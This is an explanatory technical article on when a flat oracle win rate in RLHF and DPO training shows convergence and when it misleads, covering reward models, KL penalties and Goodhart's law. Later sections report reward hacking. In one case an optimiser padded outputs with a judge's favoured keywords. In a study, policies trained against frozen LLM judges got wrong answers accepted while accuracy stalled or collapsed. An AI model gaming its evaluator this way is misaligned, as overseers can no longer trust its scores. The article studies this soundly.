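# When a plateau in oracle win rate shows that training has converged, and when it misleads

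## Reward models, oracles and win rates

In preference training, developers adjust a language model so that people, or other models standing in for people, prefer its answers. This stage follows pretraining on large bodies of text and fine-tuning on example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To track progress, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals. Each checkpoint answers the same set of prompts, and a second model compares those answers with an opponent's. The second model is called the oracle because developers treat its verdicts as the truth. The oracle win rate is the share of prompts on which the oracle prefers the checkpoint's answer.

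The win rate usually climbs quickly and then flattens. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) trained a Llama model with one billion parameters and compared it with its own starting point. Across three runs, the win rate was 57–58% after 100 rounds of training, 61–62% after 200, 62–64% after 300, 63–65% after 400 and 64–65% after 500. Between rounds 400 and 500, it changed by less than the runs differed from one another. A stretch like this, in which the score changes by less than a stated tolerance, is a plateau. Whether a plateau shows that training has converged depends on what the oracle is, which opponent the model is compared with, and what "converged" means.

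### From comparisons to a trained policy

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. Next they collect comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. (*Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that some set-ups also let the rater record a tie.) From these choices they fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. In the last step they adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.

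The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(response 1 beats response 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives 73%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same 73% as scores of 1 and 0. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over the collected pairs. A pair on which the model gave the rater's choice a 73% chance costs 0.31, and one on which it gave that choice 27% costs 1.31, so confident mistakes weigh most.

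The formula is a fairly strong assumption about people. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) show in *Preference learning made easy* that if A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C about 78% of the time. Real raters' preferences may not fit this pattern. For this reason among others, Lambert treats the reward model as a proxy for what people want.

Optimising a proxy without restraint is risky, so developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the fixed model from which training starts:

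objective = average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the policy's own responses. Measured in nats, it is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows without limit if the policy starts producing text that the reference policy would practically never produce. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that the KL penalty blocks degenerate outputs that happen to score well.

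*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives a closed-form solution to the penalised objective. The best policy's probability for each response is the reference probability times exp(reward / β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly between two answers, the better one scores one point higher, and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives the better answer 88% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.33 nats. Giving it 100% of the time would earn more reward, but the penalty would increase by more than the reward.

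Several methods recur in the experiments. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses and raises the probability of those that score above a learned estimate of the expected reward, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the learned estimate and compares each response with others to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs no separate reward model. It trains the policy on a fixed set of response pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Online DPO applies the same loss to new pairs that the current policy generates and a judge labels during training. The training data therefore change with the policy, and *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) includes this dependence in its mathematics.

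Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy's weights. The resulting distribution has a KL divergence from the original policy of ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000.

### Computing an oracle win rate

Write π for the policy and μ for the opponent. The oracle win rate is

WR(π, μ) = E[P(y beats y′ | x)],

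an average over prompts x, responses y from the policy and responses y′ from the opponent, with the oracle supplying the probability P. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, call the same quantity the total preference of one policy over another. In practice each model usually answers each prompt once, the oracle names a winner, and the estimate is (wins + ½ × ties) / prompts. Here is an invented case with five prompts:

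| Prompt | Policy's score | Opponent's score | Verdict | Credit | Bradley–Terry probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | win | 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | loss | 0 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | tie | ½ | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | win | 1 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | win | 1 | 0.55 |

The credits sum to 3.5, so the win rate is 70%. Averaging the probabilities in the last column gives only 57%, because several of the wins were narrow. With further training, a win rate based on verdicts can also stay flat while the policy's scores keep rising. For example, if the policy's score on prompt 1 rose from 2.1 to 5.0, the average probability would rise to 62%, but the verdict-based win rate would stay at 70%.

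Averaging probabilities does not remove the problem, because the logistic curve flattens. Moving from a tie to a one-point lead over an opponent raises the win probability from 50% to 73%, while moving from a three-point to a four-point lead raises it only from 95% to 98%. Once the policy is well ahead, its win rate therefore rises more slowly even if its score improves steadily.

None of this makes win rate a bad measure. Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that respects both the preferences in the data and how often each prompt and response occurs must be a win rate, or a version of it that applies an increasing function to the preference probabilities. But they take the preferences as given, so their proof doesn't show whether a particular oracle's preferences are right.

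### The choice of opponent

A win rate measured against the reference policy starts at 50% by construction, which makes early progress easy to see. But each model then has its own baseline. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) measures each model against its own fine-tuned baseline and warns that the results are not comparable across model sizes. The highest possible win rate can also be below 100%. In the earlier example with two answers, the reference policy gives the better one half the time, so a policy that always gave it would win half the comparisons and tie the rest. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate would level off at 75%.

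Comparing every policy with the same strong model puts their win rates on one scale. AlpacaEval 2.0, a public benchmark of 805 prompts, uses GPT-4-Turbo as both opponent and judge, and reports a win rate corrected for judges' preference for long answers. Singhal and colleagues report corrected win rates of 8% for their untrained one-billion-parameter Llama and 30% for an eight-billion-parameter one. A weak policy therefore starts near zero, where real improvements may turn few losses into wins.

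When the opponent is the previous checkpoint, a 50% win rate means no progress since the last save, and a flat line at 52% means steady improvement. If the checkpoints' strengths add up as Bradley–Terry scores do, then after ten such steps the last checkpoint beats the first 69% of the time. But if preferences are circular, each checkpoint might beat the one before it while none is better overall. Most of the evidence on plateaus concerns fixed opponents, against which a plateau means something different.

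### Three roles for an oracle

An oracle may also supply the training labels. Liu and colleagues ran online DPO using Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a public reward model, both to label the policy's pairs during training and to judge the win rate. Because the same model is used for training and evaluation, a flat curve is fairly direct evidence that the policy has stopped gaining by the standard it trains on, at least with that method and those settings. The flat curve is not evidence that anyone else shares that standard.

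Alternatively, the oracle labels data for fitting a smaller training judge, and the policy trains against that judge. The two judges never agree completely. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a training judge fitted to 20,000 oracle-labelled pairs matched the oracle on 85.7% of test pairs, up from 73.6% before the fitting. On the remaining pairs, training pushes the policy towards the response the oracle ranks lower. A flat oracle curve therefore has to be read alongside the training judge's curve. If both are flat, training has probably converged. If the training judge's score is still rising, the policy is still changing, and its gains and losses in oracle win rate may be cancelling out for the moment.

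An oracle that takes no part in training is a held-out judge. Anthropic's early RLHF study, as Wang and colleagues describe it, split its preference data in half, fitted a preference model to each half, trained policies against one and evaluated them with the other. A flat curve from a held-out judge has one more possible cause: the policy is changing in ways that this judge, on these prompts, does not register. The eight-billion-parameter Llama in *AERO* is a case in point. With training its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval rose from 30% to 44%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts with GPT-4.1 as judge and an older GPT-4 as opponent, the style-corrected score went from 17.0% to 17.2%. Anyone watching only Arena-Hard would have concluded that training did nothing. (The prompts and opponents differ as well as the judges, so the judge alone may not explain the gap.)

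One system can combine all three arrangements. In *AERO*, the Skywork model labels the pairs on which a small ensemble of reward models disagrees, and it supplies all of the ensemble's training data. The ensemble labels the remaining pairs, which provided about 55% of the policy's training labels in the main experiment. In an audit, its labels matched the Skywork model's on 76% of the pairs. GPT-4-Turbo evaluates the policy through AlpacaEval and is not used in training. A plateau in the Skywork win rate therefore describes a policy trained partly on the oracle's own labels and partly on an imperfect copy of them.

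### A model in the human's place

Ideally, people would judge outputs at every checkpoint to test whether an oracle's plateau matches human opinion, but that costs too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that differences in quality are often small, so each measurement takes many labels, and tracing a curve takes many measurements. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) cites expense as the reason reward models replace human raters even for supplying feedback during training.

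Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by using a reward model with six billion parameters, the "gold" model, as a simulated ground truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of between three million and three billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a proxy, with PPO or best-of-n, and scored the results with both models. Since a gold score takes only computing time, they could check it at any point and see where it diverged from the proxy score. This is how researchers first measured overoptimisation carefully.

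The design is still widely used. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trains proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and samples 8,192 responses per prompt, far more than a human panel could rate. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the Skywork model as gold for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for the larger ones, because the gold model has to be more capable than the proxy. The gap between the two models also matters, because a larger proxy in the Wasserstein experiments agreed with gold on 95% of pairs, which left little error for any corrective method to fix.

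The design does not measure human preferences directly. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains its gold evaluator on preferences inferred from Reddit votes on stories, and describes it as a learned reference point, not an independent measure of good writing. Gold labels also usually lack the inconsistency of human raters. When Liu and colleagues replaced their reward model with GPT-4o-mini to imitate some of that inconsistency, the win-rate curves became noisier and two of the competing methods changed rank relative to plain online DPO. Plateaus in simulation are probably less noisy than those a human panel would produce.

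### What "converged" can mean

Liu and colleagues report improvements "at convergence" based on oracle win rates. This usage is common, but "convergence" can mean three different things.

A plateau in oracle win rate can mean that the objective has stopped rising. With a KL penalty, the objective has a maximum, as in the two-answer example, and a policy that reaches it cannot improve the objective further. Where the policy settles depends on β. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty made the gold score level off sooner but gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence, much like stopping training early. Small updates also flatten the curve, even when there is more to learn, and Liu and colleagues used a schedule that shrinks the updates as training goes on.

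Convergence can also mean that the output distribution has stopped moving, so that the KL divergence between successive checkpoints is close to zero. This condition is stricter because a policy can keep swapping between answers that the judge scores equally without changing either the objective or the win rate.

Convergence can also mean that the behaviour users care about has stopped changing, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to pay for more training. That behaviour can still change when the policy's output distribution barely does. Suppose that on one prompt in a thousand the policy goes from refusing a dangerous request 99% of the time to complying 99% of the time, and that it behaves as before on all other prompts. Averaged over all prompts, the KL divergence between the two checkpoints is 0.0045 nats, and the win rate can move by at most a tenth of a percentage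 point.

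## The view that a plateau shows training has settled

Developers have two good reasons to treat a flat oracle win rate as a sign that training has settled. Preference training is meant to raise win rate, and theory predicts that win rate will stop rising once training succeeds.

### Why measure win rate at all

Zhang and Ranganath start from the fact that preference data record which of two answers a rater preferred, but don't score any single answer or include samples from an ideal model. They set two conditions that a method must meet to evaluate a model using only such data.

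Preference-consistency requires that, when there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have one possible answer, the evaluation rises whenever the probability that the model's answer wins rises. Prevalence-consistency requires the evaluation to weight answers by how often the model gives them. If a model gives answer A 70% of the time and answer B 30% of the time, its score must be 0.7 times the score for always giving A plus 0.3 times the score for always giving B. The same rule applies to prompts and to the opponent's answers. Preference-consistency determines the score of each individual comparison, up to an increasing function, and prevalence-consistency determines how those scores are averaged. Therefore, only a win rate, or a variant that transforms each win probability before averaging, meets both conditions.

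Accuracy on a fixed set of response pairs is not a valid measure of a policy, because the policy may almost never write those responses. Average reward is valid only if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, in which case it equals the average log-odds of winning plus a constant. Under that formula, a policy with the highest possible win rate against one opponent also has the highest possible win rate against every other, so the choice of a fixed opponent is less of a concern.

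Zhang and Ranganath ask how well each training objective tracks win rate. An objective has win-rate correspondence if improving the objective always improves win rate. It has win-rate consistency if the policy that does best on the objective also has the highest achievable win rate. Correspondence matters during training, when a developer compares imperfect checkpoints, while consistency matters only at the end. RLHF with a KL penalty has weaker versions of both. When its objective improves, either the log-odds variant of win rate has risen or the policy has drifted less from the reference policy. The best policy scores highest on that variant among policies that drift no further than it does.

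Fine-tuning on the winning responses has neither property. In the earlier example with two answers, where the reference policy chooses evenly between them, this method would teach the policy to give the better answer 75% of the time. Training would converge there, with the win rate level at 62.5%, below the maximum of 75%.

DPO has the same best policy as RLHF but lacks correspondence, partly because its data are fixed. Suppose the data contain only two answers, both decent, and training teaches the policy to rank them correctly while moving most of its probability to a third, terrible answer. The loss then improves even though the win rate collapses. An example from the same paper, with three possible answers, shows that fresh data from the current policy don't fully solve the problem. The best answer beats the middle one 90% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 60% of the time, and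 the starting policy gives the best, middle and worst answers with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 40%.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of best, middle and worst answer | 60%, 7%, 33% | 56%, 43%, 1% |
| DPO loss (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Win rate against the starting policy | 69.3% | 70.8% |
| KL divergence from the starting policy | 0.87 | 0.86 |

Policy A has a better loss than policy B, but it wins less often and has drifted further. This is partly because DPO treats changes in a policy's probabilities as predictions of which answers raters will prefer. Policy B has almost stopped giving the worst answer, which DPO treats as a prediction that raters will prefer the middle answer to the worst one 97% of the time. They actually do so 60% of the time, so the loss penalises B for overconfidence, even though dropping the worst answer helps B win.

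The gap can be much wider. With the same preferences and starting policy, a policy that gives the three answers 10%, 60% and 30% of the time has a lower loss than one that gives them 80%, 0.1% and 19.9% of the time, but wins only 51% of comparisons against the other's 78%. (The paper prints 54% and 67%, which don't follow from its stated probabilities.)

The practical advice is to save checkpoints during DPO and choose among them by win rate, not loss. Zhang and Ranganath think the mismatch between the two explains why DPO users often get good results by stopping after one pass through the data, long before the validation loss shows overfitting.

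### When the loss and the win rate part ways

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, observed the mismatch during training. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the winning response a higher probability than the losing one. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. At successive checkpoints, they had GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's responses with the reference policy's. Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. As the model's weights moved further from the reference policy, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The test loss was still falling too, so checking for ordinary overfitting would not have revealed the problem.

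Ranking accuracy is only loosely related to the DPO loss. At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. Chen and colleagues explain this by showing that, if the reference policy favours the losing response by a log-probability gap of c, the trained policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss must fall to 0.31 for a gap of 10 nats and to 0.007 for a gap of 50 nats. The loss on a pair can therefore halve without changing which response is more likely under the policy.

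The reason the win rate falls is less certain. Chen and colleagues speculate that once a policy is far from the reference policy, the part of the loss that ties the two together can damage the writing ability the policy gained in pretraining. Its success on the fixed pairs then stops predicting the quality of its writing.

Later studies found similar problems in newer models, though they mostly compare whole training runs and use task benchmarks instead of an oracle. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) covers five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. From the smallest model to the largest, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good benchmark results was −0.48, 0.37, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.05. Comparing runs with different values of β may be unfair because β rescales the loss. Among runs with the same β, the correlations were −0.67, 0.33, 0.05, 0.30 and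 0.67. The correlation for the largest model is fairly strong, but a developer would have no way to know in advance whether a low loss would go with good or bad benchmark results.

*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) tests 16 DPO configurations on customer-service tasks. The reward margin, which measures how far training has separated the chosen responses from the rejected ones, poorly predicted which checkpoint was best. Whether the chosen responses had become more likely than under the reference policy was a better predictor. The margin can grow while both responses become less likely, if the rejected one's likelihood falls faster. This result is a partial objection to relying on win rate alone, because the better predictor comes from the training data and needs no judge.

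The preference for the target metric extends beyond language models. In experiments on classifiers, *Don't stop me now* (2026) found that selecting a checkpoint by the target metric, such as accuracy, usually, though not always, sacrificed less performance than selecting it by a validation loss. How often rules based on a loss plateau stop training at the right time is a separate question.

The case against using the loss to judge training is also weaker for RLHF than for DPO. When Zhang and Ranganath trained policies with many versions of the penalised win-rate objective, runs with a better training loss tended to have a better test win rate. Training loss was a more reliable predictor of test win rate than the penalty's strength or the judge's accuracy.

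### Why the curve should level off

The previous section gave the best policy for a fixed reward r and penalty weight β. For each prompt x, it is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective, average reward minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), cancels the reference policy and leaves, for each prompt,

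objective(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when the policy equals π*. The objective therefore has a maximum, and a policy falls short of it by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. A run that reaches the maximum can't improve the objective further, so its win rate against a fixed opponent must also level off.

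A stronger penalty lowers that plateau. In the two-answer example, with a one-point reward gap and ties counted as half, the win rate against the reference policy levels off at 62% for β = 1, 69% for β = 0.5 and 74% for β = 0.25. A win rate that stays flat at 62% could therefore mean that training has fully succeeded under a strong penalty.

The formula also limits how much the win rate can still change once the objective is near its ceiling. If the objective is within δ of that ceiling, the KL divergence from π* is at most δ/β, and by Pinsker's inequality the policy's win rate is within √(δ/2β) of that of π*. For β = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, that is about seven percentage points. However, a flat win rate alone doesn't show that the objective is near its ceiling.

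Theory also predicts the familiar shape of the curve, at least in a simplified setting. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) studies an algorithm that takes a trial step, then uses the preferences at the new point to compute the real step. The policy competes against a copy of itself, with a KL penalty on both. If the updates are exact and the policy has a separate parameter for each response, the upper bound on its KL divergence from the solution is multiplied by 1 − ηβ at each update, where η is the step size. When ηβ is 0.01, this bound halves about every 69 updates, so gains would be large at first and then fade. Noise in the updates adds a constant to the bound, so a noisy run may level off a little short of the solution.

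Real training meets the conditions for these results only approximately:

- **The judge stays fixed.** Retraining the reward model changes r, which moves π* and restarts the climb.
- **The prompts stay fixed.** The ceiling is an average over prompts, and a new mix of prompts has a different ceiling.
- **The penalty stays fixed and has a finite optimum.** Lowering β partway through a run raises the achievable win rate. DPO has a further difficulty, which Chen and colleagues point out: if all the labels on a pair agree, its loss has no finite optimum and always favours a wider gap. Most preference datasets record one rater's choice or only the majority's, so a plateau under DPO may need another explanation, such as shrinking updates.
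- **The optimiser succeeds.** This is the hardest condition to take for granted.

Zhang and Ranganath's results are awkward for this view because they suggest that a run's final win rate can depend more on the optimiser than on the objective. They trained policies with PPO directly on the oracle's own win probabilities, which removed any error from an imperfect training judge. On the Anthropic data, the runs ended with win rates of 65%, 66%, 68% and 45% for β of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. A weaker penalty should allow a higher win rate, but the run with β = 0.001 finished below those with β = 0.01 and 0.1. The run with β = 1 did worse than an unchanged policy, which would have scored 50%.

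### Two studies that rely on the curve

Liu and colleagues wanted to align a model with an oracle's preferences using as few labels as possible. Their method, Sample-Efficient Alignment (SEA), trains an ensemble of small reward models alongside the policy and uses disagreement among the reward models to choose which response pairs to send to the oracle. They allowed 50,000 queries per run, tested the policy periodically on held-out prompts, and averaged three runs with different random seeds. They plotted oracle win rate against the number of queries.

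On this view, the final height of each curve is performance "at convergence". With one-billion-parameter models, for example, all three methods trained on fixed data levelled off at a win rate of about 70%, whichever loss they used. The horizontal distance between curves shows the saving in labels. SEA reached given win rates with two to five times fewer queries than online training that did not choose its pairs. Measuring this saving does not require a plateau, because both curves only need to pass through the same win rate.

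Liu and colleagues also found a bottleneck with the help of a plateau. In one variant of their system, the policy stayed frozen while the reward models learned to pick the best of several responses it generated. The win rate stopped improving once the reward models had converged, and the authors attribute the limit to the frozen policy. The plateau showed that this variant had little left to gain, but only a comparison with versions that also trained the policy showed that the system could do better.

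Zhou and colleagues used win rate to save work. They trained six algorithms for ten epochs (passes through the data) each, which produced 60 checkpoints. Their oracle was a version of Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, fine-tuned to choose between responses. It compared each checkpoint with the reference policy on 100 prompts, with ten responses per prompt. Comparing all 60 checkpoints with one another would have taken 1,770 pairings, so they kept only the two with the highest win rates from each algorithm. Three of the curves, in percent, were:

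| Epoch | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 62.5 | 70.3 | 74.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 | 77.4 | 74.9 | 75.2 |
| Nash-MD | 56.7 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| MPO | 57.7 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.9 | 58.0 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 70.2 | 67.7 | 66.3 |

The EGPO and Nash-MD curves rise quickly at first and then more slowly, much as the theory predicts. The shortlist also worked well for EGPO, whose two selected checkpoints beat every selected checkpoint from the other algorithms in direct comparison, though the narrowest margin was less than a percentage point.

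The win rate of magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) stayed between 57% and 59% for six epochs and then jumped by 13 points, so stopping the run at epoch 5 because the curve was flat would have missed most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues avoided this mistake because they completed all ten epochs before choosing a checkpoint. They used win rate to rank checkpoints that already existed, which is much safer than using it to predict that later ones will be no better.

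Even the ranking depended somewhat on the opponent. Nash-MD's selected checkpoints had slightly higher win rates against the reference policy than MPO's did, but they lost to MPO's head to head. Cyclic preferences could make such reversals worse.

### What the oracle has to get right

A developer who trusts a plateau assumes that the oracle can detect any remaining improvement. Detection gets harder as training succeeds, because successive checkpoints become more alike. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) analyses a training method that asks an oracle which of two policies is better, and finds that the oracle's ability to distinguish near-equal policies limits how close the method can get to the best one. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a small difference in reward moves the win probability away from 50% by only about a quarter of that difference. A checkpoint that is better by 0.04 points would therefore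 beat its predecessor 51% of the time, and measuring that win rate with a standard error of half a percentage point would take about 10,000 independent comparisons. With a few hundred prompts, a developer can't distinguish a slow improvement from a true plateau.

The oracle must also apply the same standard throughout. If a developer uses a commercial model as the judge and its provider updates it during the run, part of any change in the curve may come from the update. If the updated judge is stricter, the curve could stay flat while the model being trained is still improving.

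Above all, the oracle's preferences must be the ones the developer wants to satisfy. Zhang and Ranganath trained an oracle for each dataset, relabelled the training pairs with its preferences and then used it to evaluate the policies, so in their experiments the oracle was right by definition. Outside a simulation, a developer usually has evidence that the oracle agrees with people on an earlier set of responses, often from other models or from the reference policy. Treating the plateau as a sign that training has finished assumes that the oracle still agrees with people on the responses the policy writes at that point.

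## The view that a plateau shows the policy has fitted the judge

People who distrust the curve point out that training makes high-scoring responses more common, including those that score highly only because the judge is wrong about them. If the policy learns to exploit enough of the judge's mistakes, its win rate will rise, then flatten once few are left to exploit. The plateau then shows that the policy has fitted the judge, and true quality may have risen, stayed the same or fallen.

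### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and all four can affect a judge of text.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a judge might give the same essay a 6 on one reading and an 8 on another, the highest-scoring of sixteen essays is probably good, but it probably also got a lucky score.

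In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes responses out of the range in which score and quality were correlated. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in a reward model's training data, the model may keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it was trained on.

Causal Goodhart arises when score and quality are correlated but raising the score doesn't improve quality. Informative answers tend to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

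Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent that pursues its own goal by exploiting the measure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automated optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser had the model begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. The score rose, though the preamble added nothing of substance. (This is arguably causal Goodhart too. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the kinds often occur together.)

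### What noise can and can't explain

The regressional case has a simple formula. Write X for a response's true quality, Z for the judge's error and S = X + Z for the score. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a response with score s is

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction is the covariance of quality and score divided by the variance of the score. Because the error is independent of quality, that covariance equals the variance of quality. Suppose quality has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5. The fraction is then two thirds, so selecting responses that score three points higher brings two points of quality, and the third point comes from error. With an error variance of 2, the same selection brings one point of quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of Goodhart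 problem to beat, because a developer who knows the variances can discount the score accordingly.

The fraction is always positive, so this kind of noise slows the gains in quality but never reverses them. If judges had no other fault, a plateau in the score would also be a plateau in expected quality, and the first view would be right. But Gao and colleagues saw gold scores fall while proxy scores rose, which this noise alone can't explain. They attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart.

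Errors with a different distribution could also do more damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) compare light-tailed errors, such as normal ones, with heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets true quality grow without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high score yet be no better than the reference policy.

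Suppose a typical response scores about 0 but one in a million scores at least 1,000 by mistake. Raising the share of such responses to one in 200 adds at least five points to the average score and requires only about 0.04 nats of KL divergence. An oracle win rate could rise by no more than half a percentage point, because each comparison counts for at most one win.

The effect on quality depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "weak Goodhart" for cases where the correlation between score and goal fades to zero under strong optimisation, so further optimisation is useless. In "strong Goodhart", the correlation turns negative and further optimisation does harm. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds the strong version when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

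Real reward models don't seem to have such extreme tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones and found their scores mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would overrate. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points, while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. But they add that errors in practice don't seem independent of quality. A more likely danger is that a judge consistently overrates certain kinds of response, which a policy can learn to produce.

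*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's responses | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Judge's score | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The judge ranks the two common answers correctly, so it would look reliable on a sample of ordinary responses. If the KL penalty weakens gradually, the best policy first shifts towards A. Giving only A would raise the average score from 0.55 to 0.62 and acceptability from 0.74 to 0.9. If the penalty weakens further, the policy shifts to C, which adds only 0.02 to the score while acceptability falls to 0.4. A graph of the average score would therefore appear to level off while quality collapsed.

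Whether the win rate against the starting policy would also look flat depends on how the developer computes it. In the move from A to C, it would rise from 51.7% to 52.2% if the developer uses Bradley–Terry probabilities, but from 73.5% to 99% if the developer uses verdicts, because C narrowly beats A every time.

### Twelve policies and judges

The closest experimental match to this view is *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, October 2026). Wang trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, the models solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. Wang then trained them with GRPO against frozen judges, which were other language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

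Each judge saw a problem and a proposed solution but no reference answer. It was asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Each of the 12 combinations of policy and judge, which Wang calls cells, had two to four training runs. Runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and had no KL penalty.

Before this training began, Wang measured how well each judge distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the probability that the judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

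To track how far training fooled a judge, Wang set a threshold in each cell at which the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers. If F₀ is the share of wrong answers that passed the threshold at the start and F is the share that passed later, the fooled fraction is (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀). It is zero if the judge does no worse than at the start and one if it accepts every wrong answer. For the smaller policy and the three-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the share rose from 27% to 86%, a fooled fraction of about 0.8. The "plateau" in Wang's analysis is the average fooled fraction over steps 101 to 150. These are the results for the smaller policy:

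| Judge | AUC at start | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Accuracy at step 150 (33% at start) | Plateau in fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 47% → 58% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 57% → 91% | 25% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 60% → 88% | 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 59% → 94% | 21% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 60% → 91% | 11% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 62% → 100% | 2% | 0.99 |
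| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 68% → 100% | 9% | 0.98 |

Judges accepted more answers in all 11 cells where Wang recorded acceptance, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any cell, about one standard error, and it collapsed in several. The larger policy started at 61% accuracy and finished between 43% and 61%.

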